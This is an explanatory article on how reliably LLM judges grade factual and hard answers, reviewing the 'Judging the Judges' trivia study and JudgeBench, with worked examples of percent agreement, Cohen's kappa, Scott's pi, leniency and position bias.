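# The reliability of LLM judges on factual and difficult tasks: "Judging the Judges" and JudgeBench

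## What an LLM judge does and how its agreement is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that people prompt or train to grade or compare other models' answers. The practice spread from 2023 on because chatbots write free text, which simple programs grade poorly, and human graders are slow and expensive. This raises the question of how to tell whether a judge's grades are right.

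Researchers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with labels from a more trusted source and counting the matches. Two studies did this on questions that have right answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models grade answers to trivia questions and compared the grades with those of human graders. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave judges a right and a wrong answer to each hard question and asked which was better. Interpreting their results requires attention to where the labels come from and what an agreement figure measures.

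### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

Most LLM judges are ordinary chat models with a special prompt. The prompt that Thakur and colleagues used contains an instruction, a trivia question, one or more reference answers (known correct answers) and the response of the model being tested, called the exam-taker. In their sample prompt, the question is which Australian Roger Federer beat to win his first Wimbledon title in 2003, and the reference answer is "Mark Philippoussis". The judge has to reply with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". The exam-taker's score is the share of "correct" verdicts.

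A judge in this position has to decide whether two pieces of text mean the same thing and whether a vaguer answer still counts as correct, which doesn't require any knowledge of tennis.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge usually has no reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which gave the practice its name, includes a prompt that presents a question followed by the answers of "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The prompt instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard length and order. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie. (A third format asks for a score from 1 to 10 on a single answer.) *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) writes the score with a reference as J(a, r),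 a function of the answer and the reference, and the score in a pairwise comparison as J(a, b), a function of the two answers. Without a reference, the judge has to work out for itself what is true.

Judging answers to a problem can be harder for an LLM than solving it. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with a pair of answers shown in both orders, for a total of 20 verdicts. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate run and the judge prompt included that solution as a reference. GPT-4 wrote the reference solutions itself, so it could often solve the problems but was misled by the wrong answers it was judging.

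The order of the answers can also affect the verdict through position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular place. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and an early Claude model only 24%. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. JudgeBench also shows each pair in both orders but combines the two verdicts by a somewhat different rule.

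According to Tan and colleagues, developers use LLM judges' verdicts to rank models, to supply the reward during training, and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Reward models, which give each answer a numerical score, are also used to supply the training reward. The effect of an error depends on the use. A judge that overrates every model's answers equally may still rank the models correctly, but in training the same error rewards the model for wrong answers.

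### Preference labels and verified labels

A preference label records which answer human raters liked better. Human taste is about the only standard for judging responses to a request like "write a travel blog post about Hawaii". For MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions by Zheng and colleagues, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers they preferred. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time on first-turn answers, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. When ties and order-dependent verdicts are included, GPT-4's agreement with humans drops to 66% and agreement among humans drops to 63%.

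A verified label comes from an answer key or from a program that checks the answer. Tan and colleagues argue that hard questions need verified labels because crowd workers short of time can't check a proof or code, and tend to pick the answer that looks more plausible or is longer. They propose judging answers first on whether they follow the instruction, then on correctness, and last on style. If the question asks for the capital of Spain, "1+1=2" is true but doesn't address the question, so it should lose to "Barcelona", which is wrong but does. "Barcelona" should lose to any correct answer to the question, whatever its style.

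A judge can agree well with human preferences and still do badly on verified labels. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on both kinds of label. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, Llama 3.3 70B matched the human votes on 84.1% of pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.9%. On the verified labels of JudgeBench, they scored 66.4% and 96.4% respectively. Validating them only against human preferences would have missed this difference.

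Some disagreement between judges is surely a matter of taste, but a good part of what looks like taste is disagreement about facts, where at least one of the two judges is wrong. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50,013 answer pairs and asked 21 judges to choose an overall winner and to compare the answers separately on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons (after the removal of two judges with severe position bias). But they agreed only 66.0% of the time on which answer had the correct final result, and 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy.

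### Percent agreement, kappa and pi

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It includes matches that happen by luck. Two raters who choose between "correct" and "incorrect" by coin flip will match half the time on average, and if each says "correct" on a random 90% of items, they will match 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both correct for this, with the same formula:

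(p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the percent agreement written as a fraction, and p_e is the fraction of items on which the raters would match by luck alone. The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. Conventions for interpreting values between 0 and 1 vary. Verga and colleagues call a kappa above 0.8 strong and one above 0.6 moderate, whereas Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, treat 0.6 as the threshold for high agreement.

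The two coefficients differ only in p_e. Let h be the share of answers the human marks correct and j the share the judge marks correct.

- For kappa, each rater keeps their own rate: p_e = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j).
- For pi, both raters get the pooled rate m = (h + j)/2, so p_e = m² + (1 − m)².

Suppose a human marks 400 answers and finds 300 correct, so the exam-taker's true score is 75%. Three judges then mark the same answers. A true positive is an answer that both the human and the judge call correct, and a false positive is one that only the judge calls correct. A false negative is a correct answer that the judge rejects, and a true negative is a wrong answer that it rejects.

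| | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Percent agreement | Kappa | Pi | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 280 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 85% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 80% |
| Judge 2 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 0 | −0.14 | 100% |
| Judge 3 | 300 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 85% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 90% |

Judge 1 agrees with the human on 340 of 400 answers, or 85%. It marks 80% of answers correct and the human marks 75% correct, so for kappa the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65, and kappa = 0.20/0.35, about 0.57. For pi, the pooled rate is 77.5%, which gives p_e = 0.651, and pi is also about 0.57. A judge that marked 80% of answers correct at random would agree with the human on about 65% of them, so chance could account for more than half of the observed agreement.

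Judge 2 calls every answer correct, which it could do without reading any of them, and it still reaches 75% agreement, which might look respectable. Its kappa is exactly 0 and its pi is −0.14. They differ because kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of "correct" verdicts, which adjusts for the difference between the two rates. Pi calculates it as if both raters shared one rate, so any difference in rates counts as disagreement. This is the main argument for pi, since the aim is to catch lenient judges, and it is why Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to pi in a later version of their paper. The choice usually makes little difference. The coefficients are equal when the two rates are equal, and for Judge 1 they differ by less than 0.002.

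Judge 3 has the same 85% agreement as Judge 1, but all 60 of its errors favour the exam-taker, so the score it gives is 15 points too high instead of 5. If the errors had split evenly, 30 each way, the score would have been exactly right, with kappa and pi at 0.60. So 85% agreement is compatible with a score error of 0, 5 or 15 points, and kappa and pi fall only from 0.60 to about 0.5 across that range. Neither coefficient measures the score error, and an accurate score is not evidence that the individual marks are right.

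Nor is the 5-point error a constant that one could subtract. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, spell out the arithmetic: the measured score equals the judge's pass rate on correct answers times the true score, plus its pass rate on wrong answers times the rest. Judge 1 passes 93.3% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. A model with a true score of 75% therefore gets 80%, but a model with a true score of 50% gets 66.7%. A real gap of 25 points has shrunk to 13.3. The shrinkage factor is the difference between the two pass rates, 0.53 here, which statisticians call Youden's J. For Judge 2 it is zero, and every model scores 100%. (All this assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model, which a judge with a soft spot for one model's style would not do.)

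### When nearly all the labels are the same

With chance correction, the same judge can score very differently depending on the mix of correct and wrong answers. A judge that marks 90% of correct answers as correct and 90% of wrong answers as wrong would have 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.80 on a set of 200 correct and 200 wrong answers. On a set of 380 correct and 20 wrong answers, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would fall to 0.43 and pi to 0.42. Kappa falls because the agreement expected by chance rises from 0.50 to 0.82, which leaves little room to exceed it.

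Medical statisticians have known this for decades as the kappa paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) presents two tables of 100 items, both with 85% agreement, where kappa is 0.70 for the table with balanced labels and 0.32 for the one with skewed labels. Zec and colleagues found a more extreme case in real data, in which three raters classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomised individuals or communities. The raters agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was only 0.04 because nearly every trial had randomised individuals. Pi has the same problem, since *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes the effect as a property of all kappa-like measures.

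Kappa can fall well below raw agreement when one category dominates the labels, and this happens regularly with LLM judges. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a dataset with 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the gap to one dominant category. In safety evaluation, the answer to "did the model refuse?" can be "no" almost every time, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa. The extreme case is RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models. Norman and colleagues point out that the better answer in each pair is always in position A. If every label is "A", observed and expected agreement both equal the share of times the judge picks A, so kappa is zero even for a judge that is right 99% of the time. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, their judges'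 kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

A low kappa can still reflect a real weakness in a judge's verdicts on a particular dataset. In the example with 380 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, the judge marks 56 answers as wrong, but only 18 of them are. Its "incorrect" verdicts are therefore mistaken about two times in three, and a judge that passed every answer would have had 95% agreement. The kappa of 0.43 reflects this weakness, but it can't be compared with a kappa from a dataset with a different mix of correct and wrong answers.

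Statisticians have proposed coefficients that stay high under skew. Zec and colleagues recommend AC1, and Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic. Neither seems much help for the 400 trivia answers, because both barely distinguish Judge 1, which makes some mistakes, from Judge 2, which calls every answer correct. AC1 is 0.77 for Judge 1 and 0.68 for Judge 2, and the B-statistic is 0.79 and 0.75.

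Collot and colleagues argue instead that if the labels are the truth, correcting for chance is irrelevant, and one should report accuracy on each class or the average of the two, called balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is 0.77 for Judge 1 and 0.50 for Judge 2. They give an example with 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which violate a safety policy. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. Judge B has higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%) and higher kappa when calculated from their counts (0.42 to 0.38). Judge A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75) and also preserves more of the true difference between two models. Their argument seems right for comparing models, but Judge B might still be the better choice if a person had to review every flagged response.

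Pairwise comparison mostly avoids the problem. If the correct answer is equally likely to be in either position, the expected chance agreement p_e is 0.5 whatever the judge does, and kappa is twice the agreement minus one. Percent agreement then contains the same information as kappa, with 50% as the chance level. In single-answer grading, a strong model gets most trivia questions right, so most of the labels are "correct" and shuffling can't balance them.

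## Agreement with human graders on trivia answers

Thakur and colleagues chose trivia because people rarely disagree about whether a trivia answer matches the answer key, so if an LLM judge and a human disagree, the judge is probably wrong.

"Judging the Judges" used 400 random questions from TriviaQA, a dataset of about 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz websites, each with a list of acceptable short answers. Nine exam-taker models answered them: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and of Meta's Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B (the numbers are billions of parameters). Base models continue text, and chat models follow instructions.

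Eleven LLMs then judged every answer with the reference answers in the prompt. They ranged from the small Gemma 2B to GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B, and included JudgeLM 7B, a model built for judging. Two simple programs served as baselines. "Exact match" accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference, ignoring capitalization, and "contains" accepts any answer that includes a reference.

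To check the human labels, three people graded the same 1,200 answers. On average, each agreed with the majority vote 98.5% of the time, with a pi of 0.962, so a single person graded each answer from then on. The 98.5% slightly overstates how well the graders agreed with each other, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. If each grader dissents on about 1.5% of answers, someone dissents on about 4.4%, and any given pair disagrees on two-thirds of those. Two graders therefore agree about 97% of the time, which corresponds to a pi of about 0.92. This pairwise agreement is the fairer benchmark for a judge whose verdicts are compared with a single person's.

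### How far the scores were off

The best judges, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, reached a pi of 0.88, followed by GPT-4 Turbo at 0.87. The top score is 0.08 below the published human figure but only about 0.04 below the pairwise one. The other judges were well behind, with Gemma 2B last at 0.26. The table shows six of the judges and the "contains" program. The human graders gave the nine exam-takers an average score of 69.75%.

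| Judge | Pi | Average score given | Largest error on one exam-taker | Rank correlation, published | Rank correlation, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | 72.4% | +7.5 points | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 71.2% | +8.25 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 68.6% | −4.25 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 72.4% | +14 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 79.8% | +18.25 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
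| Contains | 0.64 | 55.0% | −21.5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.59 | 83.0% | +26.25 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Thakur and colleagues report that the best judges' scores are off by up to 5 points. Their score table shows that this holds for GPT-4 Turbo but not for the two 70B Llama judges, which overrated Llama-2 13B chat by 7.5 and 8.25 points. All five Llama and Mistral judges in the table made their largest error on that model. The 70B judges were never off by more than 3.5 points on the other eight models they graded, so a judge's error on one model poorly predicts its error on another.

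A judge can have high percent agreement with humans and still misstate scores. Llama-3 8B agreed with the humans well over 80% of the time, yet it overrated every exam-taker, by between 5.75 and 26.25 points. Thakur and colleagues also report that judges with more than 90% agreement can misstate a score by more than 10 points. This can happen when the agreement is an average over several exam-takers. It can't happen on a single set of answers, because a judge that disagrees on fewer than 10% of them shifts the score by less than 10 points, even if all its errors go the same way. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, had a pi of 0.77, which corresponds to an average agreement of about 90%, but it gave Llama-2 13B chat 70.5% where the human gave 56.5%.

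### Why a substring match ranks models well

"Contains" underrated every exam-taker by 10 to 21.5 points but ranked them in almost the same order as the human graders did. Its Spearman's rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.99, the highest of the thirteen graders. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The "contains" program misses correct answers that use different wording, but it misses a similar share of correct answers for every model. Its score was between 70% and 82% of the human score in all nine cases. Lowering every score by roughly the same proportion keeps the models in the same order if their true scores are far enough apart, and here those ranged from 56% to 91.5%. The only pair it swapped was Llama-2 13B chat and Mistral 7B chat, whose human scores differed by 4.25 points.

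"Contains" preserved the order of the models better than the gaps between them. Humans scored GPT-4 Turbo 7.75 points above the Llama-2 70B base model, while "contains" put them only 2 points apart. How consistently a method grades different models also matters more than how strict it is. Exact match is stricter than "contains", but how much stricter depends heavily on how a model phrases its answers. It gave Llama-2 13B chat 0.25%, or one answer in 400, presumably because that model nearly always added a few words. The rank correlation between exact match and human graders was only 0.67.

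Small differences between the judges' correlations are unreliable. Each published correlation is an average over five random subsets, each containing six of the nine exam-taker models. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B ranked all nine in the same order, so the difference between their published figures (0.98 and 0.93) presumably comes from which subsets were drawn. With all nine models included, Mistral 7B ranks them slightly less well than GPT-4 Turbo and the best Llama judges, although Thakur and colleagues conclude that it does as well as GPT-4 Turbo and better than those Llama judges. The human ranking is also partly arbitrary, because three of the exam-takers scored between 71.75% and 72.75%, a spread of four answers.

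### Which answers the judges got wrong

Under-specified answers were the hardest errors to catch. The human guidelines count "December" as wrong if the reference is "December 20", but GPT-4 Turbo caught only 33.9% of such answers. It caught 90.1% of answers that listed too many names, such as one that adds James I to the five Tudor monarchs. How precise an answer has to be is partly a convention, so a judge may accept some under-specified answers because it applies a looser standard, not because it fails to compare the texts.

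"Judging the Judges" also tested the judges on dummy answers, which were always "Yes", always "Sure", or a repeat of the question. All of these answers are wrong. Most judges handled the repeated question well, but several accepted many of the "Yes" and "Sure" answers. Llama-2 70B did so often, even though its agreement with human graders on real answers was 0.69 (Scott's pi). One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that a judge given an irrelevant answer grades one of the reference answers instead. In a fourth test, each answer was copied word for word from a reference, and some judges still marked a few of these wrong.

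Smaller judges were also sensitive to the order of the reference answers. When an exam-taker answered that Aberdeen is known as "Granite City", Llama-2 7B accepted the answer if "Granite City" came first in the list and rejected it if another variant, such as "The Granite City", came first. On a question about the base whiskey in a Sazerac cocktail, one ordering led Llama-2 7B to reject "rye whiskey" and assert that the correct answer was bourbon, even though all the references pointed to rye.

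### The leniency model

To measure leniency, Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge grades an answer accurately with probability P_c. Otherwise it ignores the answer's actual correctness and says "correct" with probability P_+. This gives two equations:

pass rate on correct answers = P_c + (1 − P_c)P_+

pass rate on wrong answers = (1 − P_c)P_+

Subtracting the second from the first shows that P_c is the difference between the two pass rates, which is the Youden's J from the discussion of score errors. P_+ is the error rate on wrong answers divided by the sum of the error rates on wrong and correct answers. A value of 0.5 means the judge is equally unreliable on both, and a higher value means it is worse at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting correct ones.

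Most judges were lenient, in that their P_+ was well above 0.5. For GPT-4 Turbo, P_c was 0.87 and P_+ was 0.69, which means that it passed about 9% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of correct ones. It still scored seven of the nine exam-takers, including itself, lower than the humans did. Correct answers were more than twice as common as wrong ones, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Even a lenient judge can score a strong model slightly too low, because the model gives many correct answers that the judge might reject and few wrong ones that it might pass.

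The model describes the errors but doesn't explain them. It has two unknowns and two measured rates, so it can fit practically any judge, and the 0.98 correlation between P_c and pi that Thakur and colleagues offer as validation follows almost entirely from the arithmetic. The assumption of random guessing also looks doubtful because many errors involve under-specified answers.

Some of the published values are also inconsistent with the paper's score table. If s is the true share of correct answers, the model implies an average score of sP_c + (1 − P_c)P_+. This matches the table to within about a point for six of the eleven judges, but it is off by 5 to 21 points for the other five (Gemma 2B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, JudgeLM and Mistral 7B). For example, JudgeLM's P_+ of 0.19 would make it a very strict judge with an average score of 54%, but the table shows 75%. The values for all five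 judges match the scores in an earlier version of the paper, so they were probably never updated. The general finding of leniency still holds, since most of the weaker judges give much higher scores than the humans in the current table.

### From kappa to pi

In the revision of their paper, Thakur and colleagues justify the switch from kappa to pi by citing published criticisms of kappa's theoretical basis. The switch changed the values little. The chance-agreement terms of the two coefficients differ by (h − j)²/2, where h and j are the shares of answers that the human and the judge mark correct. For Llama-3 8B, h is 69.75% and j is 83%, so the terms differ by less than 0.01, and a pi of 0.59 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.60.

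An earlier version of "Judging the Judges", however, gave Llama-3 8B a kappa of 0.81. The model's verdicts must have changed between versions, because the average score it gave rose from 71% to 83% while the human scores stayed almost the same. Llama-2 70B's kappa dropped from 0.80 to 0.69, whereas those of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B rose slightly. The reason may be a change of prompt, since the revision based its judge prompts on the guidelines for human graders. In a separate comparison of four prompts, Thakur and colleagues had found that only the strongest judges benefited from detailed guidelines, while the others agreed less with humans as the instructions got longer. If the prompt change is the cause, it affected measured agreement far more than the choice of coefficient did.

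The formula for pi in the revision's appendix is also wrong, because it uses the chance term for kappa. If the calculations followed the printed formula, the published values are kappas. This would make almost no difference for the best judges, whose average scores are within 3 points of the human average.

### Whether trivia errors predict errors on harder tasks

Thakur and colleagues argue that if even the best judges differ from humans in such a simple setup, people should be cautious about using judges in more complex ones. This caution seems right, since a judge that accepts "Sure" as the name of a tennis player has a defect that could also affect other tasks. But the study can't show that judges get worse as questions get harder, because it used one dataset and didn't sort the questions by difficulty.

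It's also unclear what "harder" would mean for these judges, because a question that is very hard to answer can be trivial to grade with a reference answer.

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) offers a rough comparison. Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 70B answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, then judged the answers using reference answers. The highest kappa between a judge and the human majority was 0.93 on TriviaQA and 0.78 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

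All three judges agreed on 86% of Mistral 7B's TriviaQA answers but only 72% of its TruthfulQA answers. The three human graders also agreed less often on TruthfulQA, at 82% against 93%. Difficulty for the exam-taker doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Mistral 7B did about equally well on both datasets, answering 63% of the TriviaQA questions and 60% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly. A better explanation is that TruthfulQA answers are harder to match to a reference, because a true statement about a misconception can take many forms. The judges weren't lenient on TruthfulQA either, as their majority vote gave Llama-3.1 70B 48%, against 55% from the humans. These figures are imprecise, with only 100 questions per dataset, but they suggest that grading with a reference depends more on how clearly the reference shows whether an answer is correct than on how hard the question is.

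### Newer judges and incomplete references

On clean questions, recent judges agree with a human about as often as humans agree with each other. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to grade short factual answers against references, and a human annotator graded a sample of 50 answers per model for each type of question. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 98.0% of answers to questions with a single correct answer, and on 99.3% where any of several answers would do. The best judges in the trivia study had a pi of 0.88, which converts to about 95% agreement. The two studies used different questions, though, and those in *Why Don't You Know?* were unusually clean because annotators had checked them in advance, looked up the single answers online, and rewritten or discarded unclear questions.

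Ordinary answer keys omit some correct answers, and a judge can't correct for this by matching responses to the key more carefully. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined answers from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions question sets that had already been labelled against reference answers. Annotators looked up the facts without seeing the references. Based on these checks, Feng et al. estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled wrong were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were factually wrong.

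A judge that sees only the references inherits these mistakes. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, gave correct-or-incorrect verdicts from the references, it passed just 2.7% of the factually wrong answers but rejected 19.8% of the correct ones. In the leniency model that is a P_+ of about 0.12, the opposite of the bias found in 2024. (The sample was stratified by the old labels, so the rates may differ on an ordinary set of answers.)

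The trivia study couldn't have detected this kind of error because its human graders also worked from the references. If a correct answer was missing from the list, human and judge would both mark it wrong, and this would count as agreement. TriviaQA's long lists of alternative answers probably made such errors less common. In a small side experiment, Thakur and colleagues kept only questions with fewer than 10 or 20 references, and percent agreement fell by 5 to 10 points for every judge.

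Feng and colleagues propose a grader that accepts an answer if it matches a reference and otherwise checks it against facts from Wikipedia. With the same DeepSeek model, this grader rejected 8.2% of correct answers, down from 19.8%, but accepted 7.3% of wrong answers, up from 2.7%. The plain reference-based judge was more accurate on answers that the old labels marked correct. The Wikipedia check helps mainly where the answer key is incomplete or out of date.

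## Choosing the correct answer in hard pairs: JudgeBench and later re-tests

JudgeBench measures how often a judge without a reference answer can pick the right one of two plausible answers to a hard question.

### How Tan and colleagues built the pairs

Tan and colleagues assumed that a model that answers a question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They took questions with known answers from three public collections: college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, logic puzzles and competition maths from LiveBench, and programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program checked the answers. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and wrongly, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. The final set has 350 pairs: 154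 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

The same model wrote both answers in a pair, so style does little to help a judge identify the correct one. Correct answers average 562 tokens (word fragments) and wrong ones 561, so preferring longer answers doesn't help either. The checking program sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its formatting, which would have let judges use formatting to choose. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers too, and removed those on which it disagreed with the program.

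Only 347 of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions produced both right and wrong answers, so a JudgeBench score doesn't measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary exam questions. If a developer uses a judge to choose between two GPT-4o answers to a random MMLU-Pro question, both answers will be right or both wrong at least about three-quarters of the time, and the choice won't matter. A judge that errs on a third of the pairs with one right and one wrong answer would therefore pick the wrong answer over the right one on at most about 8% of questions.

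### What a guesser would score

Each judge sees every pair twice, the second time with the answers in reverse order. It scores a point if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts or two ties score zero.

Under this rule, the score from guessing depends on how the judge guesses. A judge that flips a coin for each verdict gets 25%, and one that always picks the first answer gets 0%. A judge that chooses for some irrelevant reason, such as tone, and makes the same choice after the swap gets 50%. All three are right in half of their individual verdicts. If there are no ties, the general relation is

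score = a − f/2

where a is the share of individual verdicts that are right and f is the share of pairs on which the judge changes its choice when the order changes. Each such pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one but earns no credit. (Ties raise the baseline for independent guesses. A judge that picks the first answer, the second answer or a tie with equal probability gets 33%.)

Some judges do guess consistently. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that relies on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's content. The judge scored 47.5% on JudgeBench (uncertainty range 42.6% to 51.8%). That score fits a judge that usually sticks to its choice but can't tell which answer is correct.

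Tan and colleagues use 50% as the chance level for every judge. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt that asks only for a preference, which they conclude is no better than random guessing. It scored 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. With 350 pairs, the sampling error on either score is about 5 points each way, so 50.9% is compatible with chance, while the low end of the range around 56.6% is just above it.

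But 50% is the right baseline only if GPT-4o almost never changed its choice when the order changed, which is unlikely. When Norman and colleagues later showed GPT-4o each pair in a single order, it was right 66.7% of the time. If its individual verdicts were about as accurate under Tan and colleagues' prompts, the formula implies that it contradicted itself on roughly 32% of pairs with the plain prompt and 20% with the fuller one. A guesser that contradicted itself that often would score 34% and 40%, respectively. GPT-4o therefore seems to have had a modest ability to spot the correct answer, but lost much of the credit by changing its choice when the order changed. A score near 50% is still poor for someone who needs a dependable verdict on each pair.

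### Scores of the first judges

The table shows percentage scores for five of the models that Tan and colleagues tested with the fuller prompt. The last four rows are for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025, lets the user set how much it reasons, and the table gives its scores at the low and high settings.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All pairs |
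|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini (low) | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 80.9 |

More reasoning helped much less on knowledge than on puzzles and code. From its low to its high reasoning setting, o3-mini gained 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding. Its gain on knowledge was under 5 points, which is within sampling error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, beat DeepSeek-R1 on knowledge. A judge can check a logic puzzle step by step, but thinking longer may not supply a fact of law or chemistry that the judge doesn't know.

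The scores for single categories are rough. When Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge set from 154 to 770 pairs, the six models they re-tested ranked in the same order, but some scores moved by about 4 points.

Of the ten models fine-tuned for judging, eight scored between 13% and 40%, and the other two, both from the company Skywork, scored 53.4% and 57.4%. Practical failures explain a good part of the low scores. PandaLM and JudgeLM can read only 2,048 tokens at once, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of many answers. PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts, and one version of Prometheus 2 gave 246 unusable verdicts, such as "10/10". JudgeLM 7B, which was also a judge in the trivia study, gave contradictory verdicts on 59.7% of pairs.

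These low scores don't mean that the judges preferred wrong answers. JudgeLM 7B scored 25.1%, while random guesses that contradicted each other as often as its verdicts did would score about 20%, ignoring its few ties. The smaller Skywork judge never declared a tie and contradicted itself on 18.9% of pairs, so 62.9% of its individual verdicts were right. With the plain prompt, the general-purpose model Mistral 7B picked the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts and scored 7.4%.

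Letting models discuss the answers didn't help either. ChatEval, in which two copies of GPT-4o with different roles debate and then grade each answer, scored 34%, well below GPT-4o on its own.

### The judges of 2026

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on the same 350 pairs. They calculated percent agreement from one verdict per pair, so random guessing would score 50% and there is no penalty for inconsistency. In separate runs, they measured how often 17 of the judges changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed. Subtracting half of that rate from the percent agreement gives a rough estimate of the score under Tan and colleagues' rule.

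| Judge | Agreement, one order | Kappa | Verdict changed with order | Estimated order-swapped score | Kappa on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.841 | 2.0% | 95% | 0.511 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 2.2% | 95% | 0.489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 0.782 | 8.5% | 88% | 0.484 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.4% | 0.720 | 12.1% | 80% | 0.461 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 10.5% | 76% | 0.457 |
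| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% | 0.487 | 18.1% | 66% | 0.451 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 0.325 | 38.0% | 49% | 0.396 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 0.309 | not measured | – | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.283 | 25.3% | 54% | 0.465 |

The estimates can be checked against one model that appears in both studies. GPT-4o-mini comes out at 49%, and Tan and colleagues measured 50.0%.

In about a year, the top score rose from 80.9% in Tan and colleagues' paper to an estimated 95% or so for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most judges changed their verdicts more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, but these two did so less often.

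The gains may be larger than the table shows, because Norman and colleagues switched off or sharply limited the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. This probably explains why GPT-5.4 scores below o3-mini, a much older and smaller model that could reason at length. But some of the newer models may have seen the questions in training, since the questions had been public for well over a year. Norman and colleagues didn't test for this.

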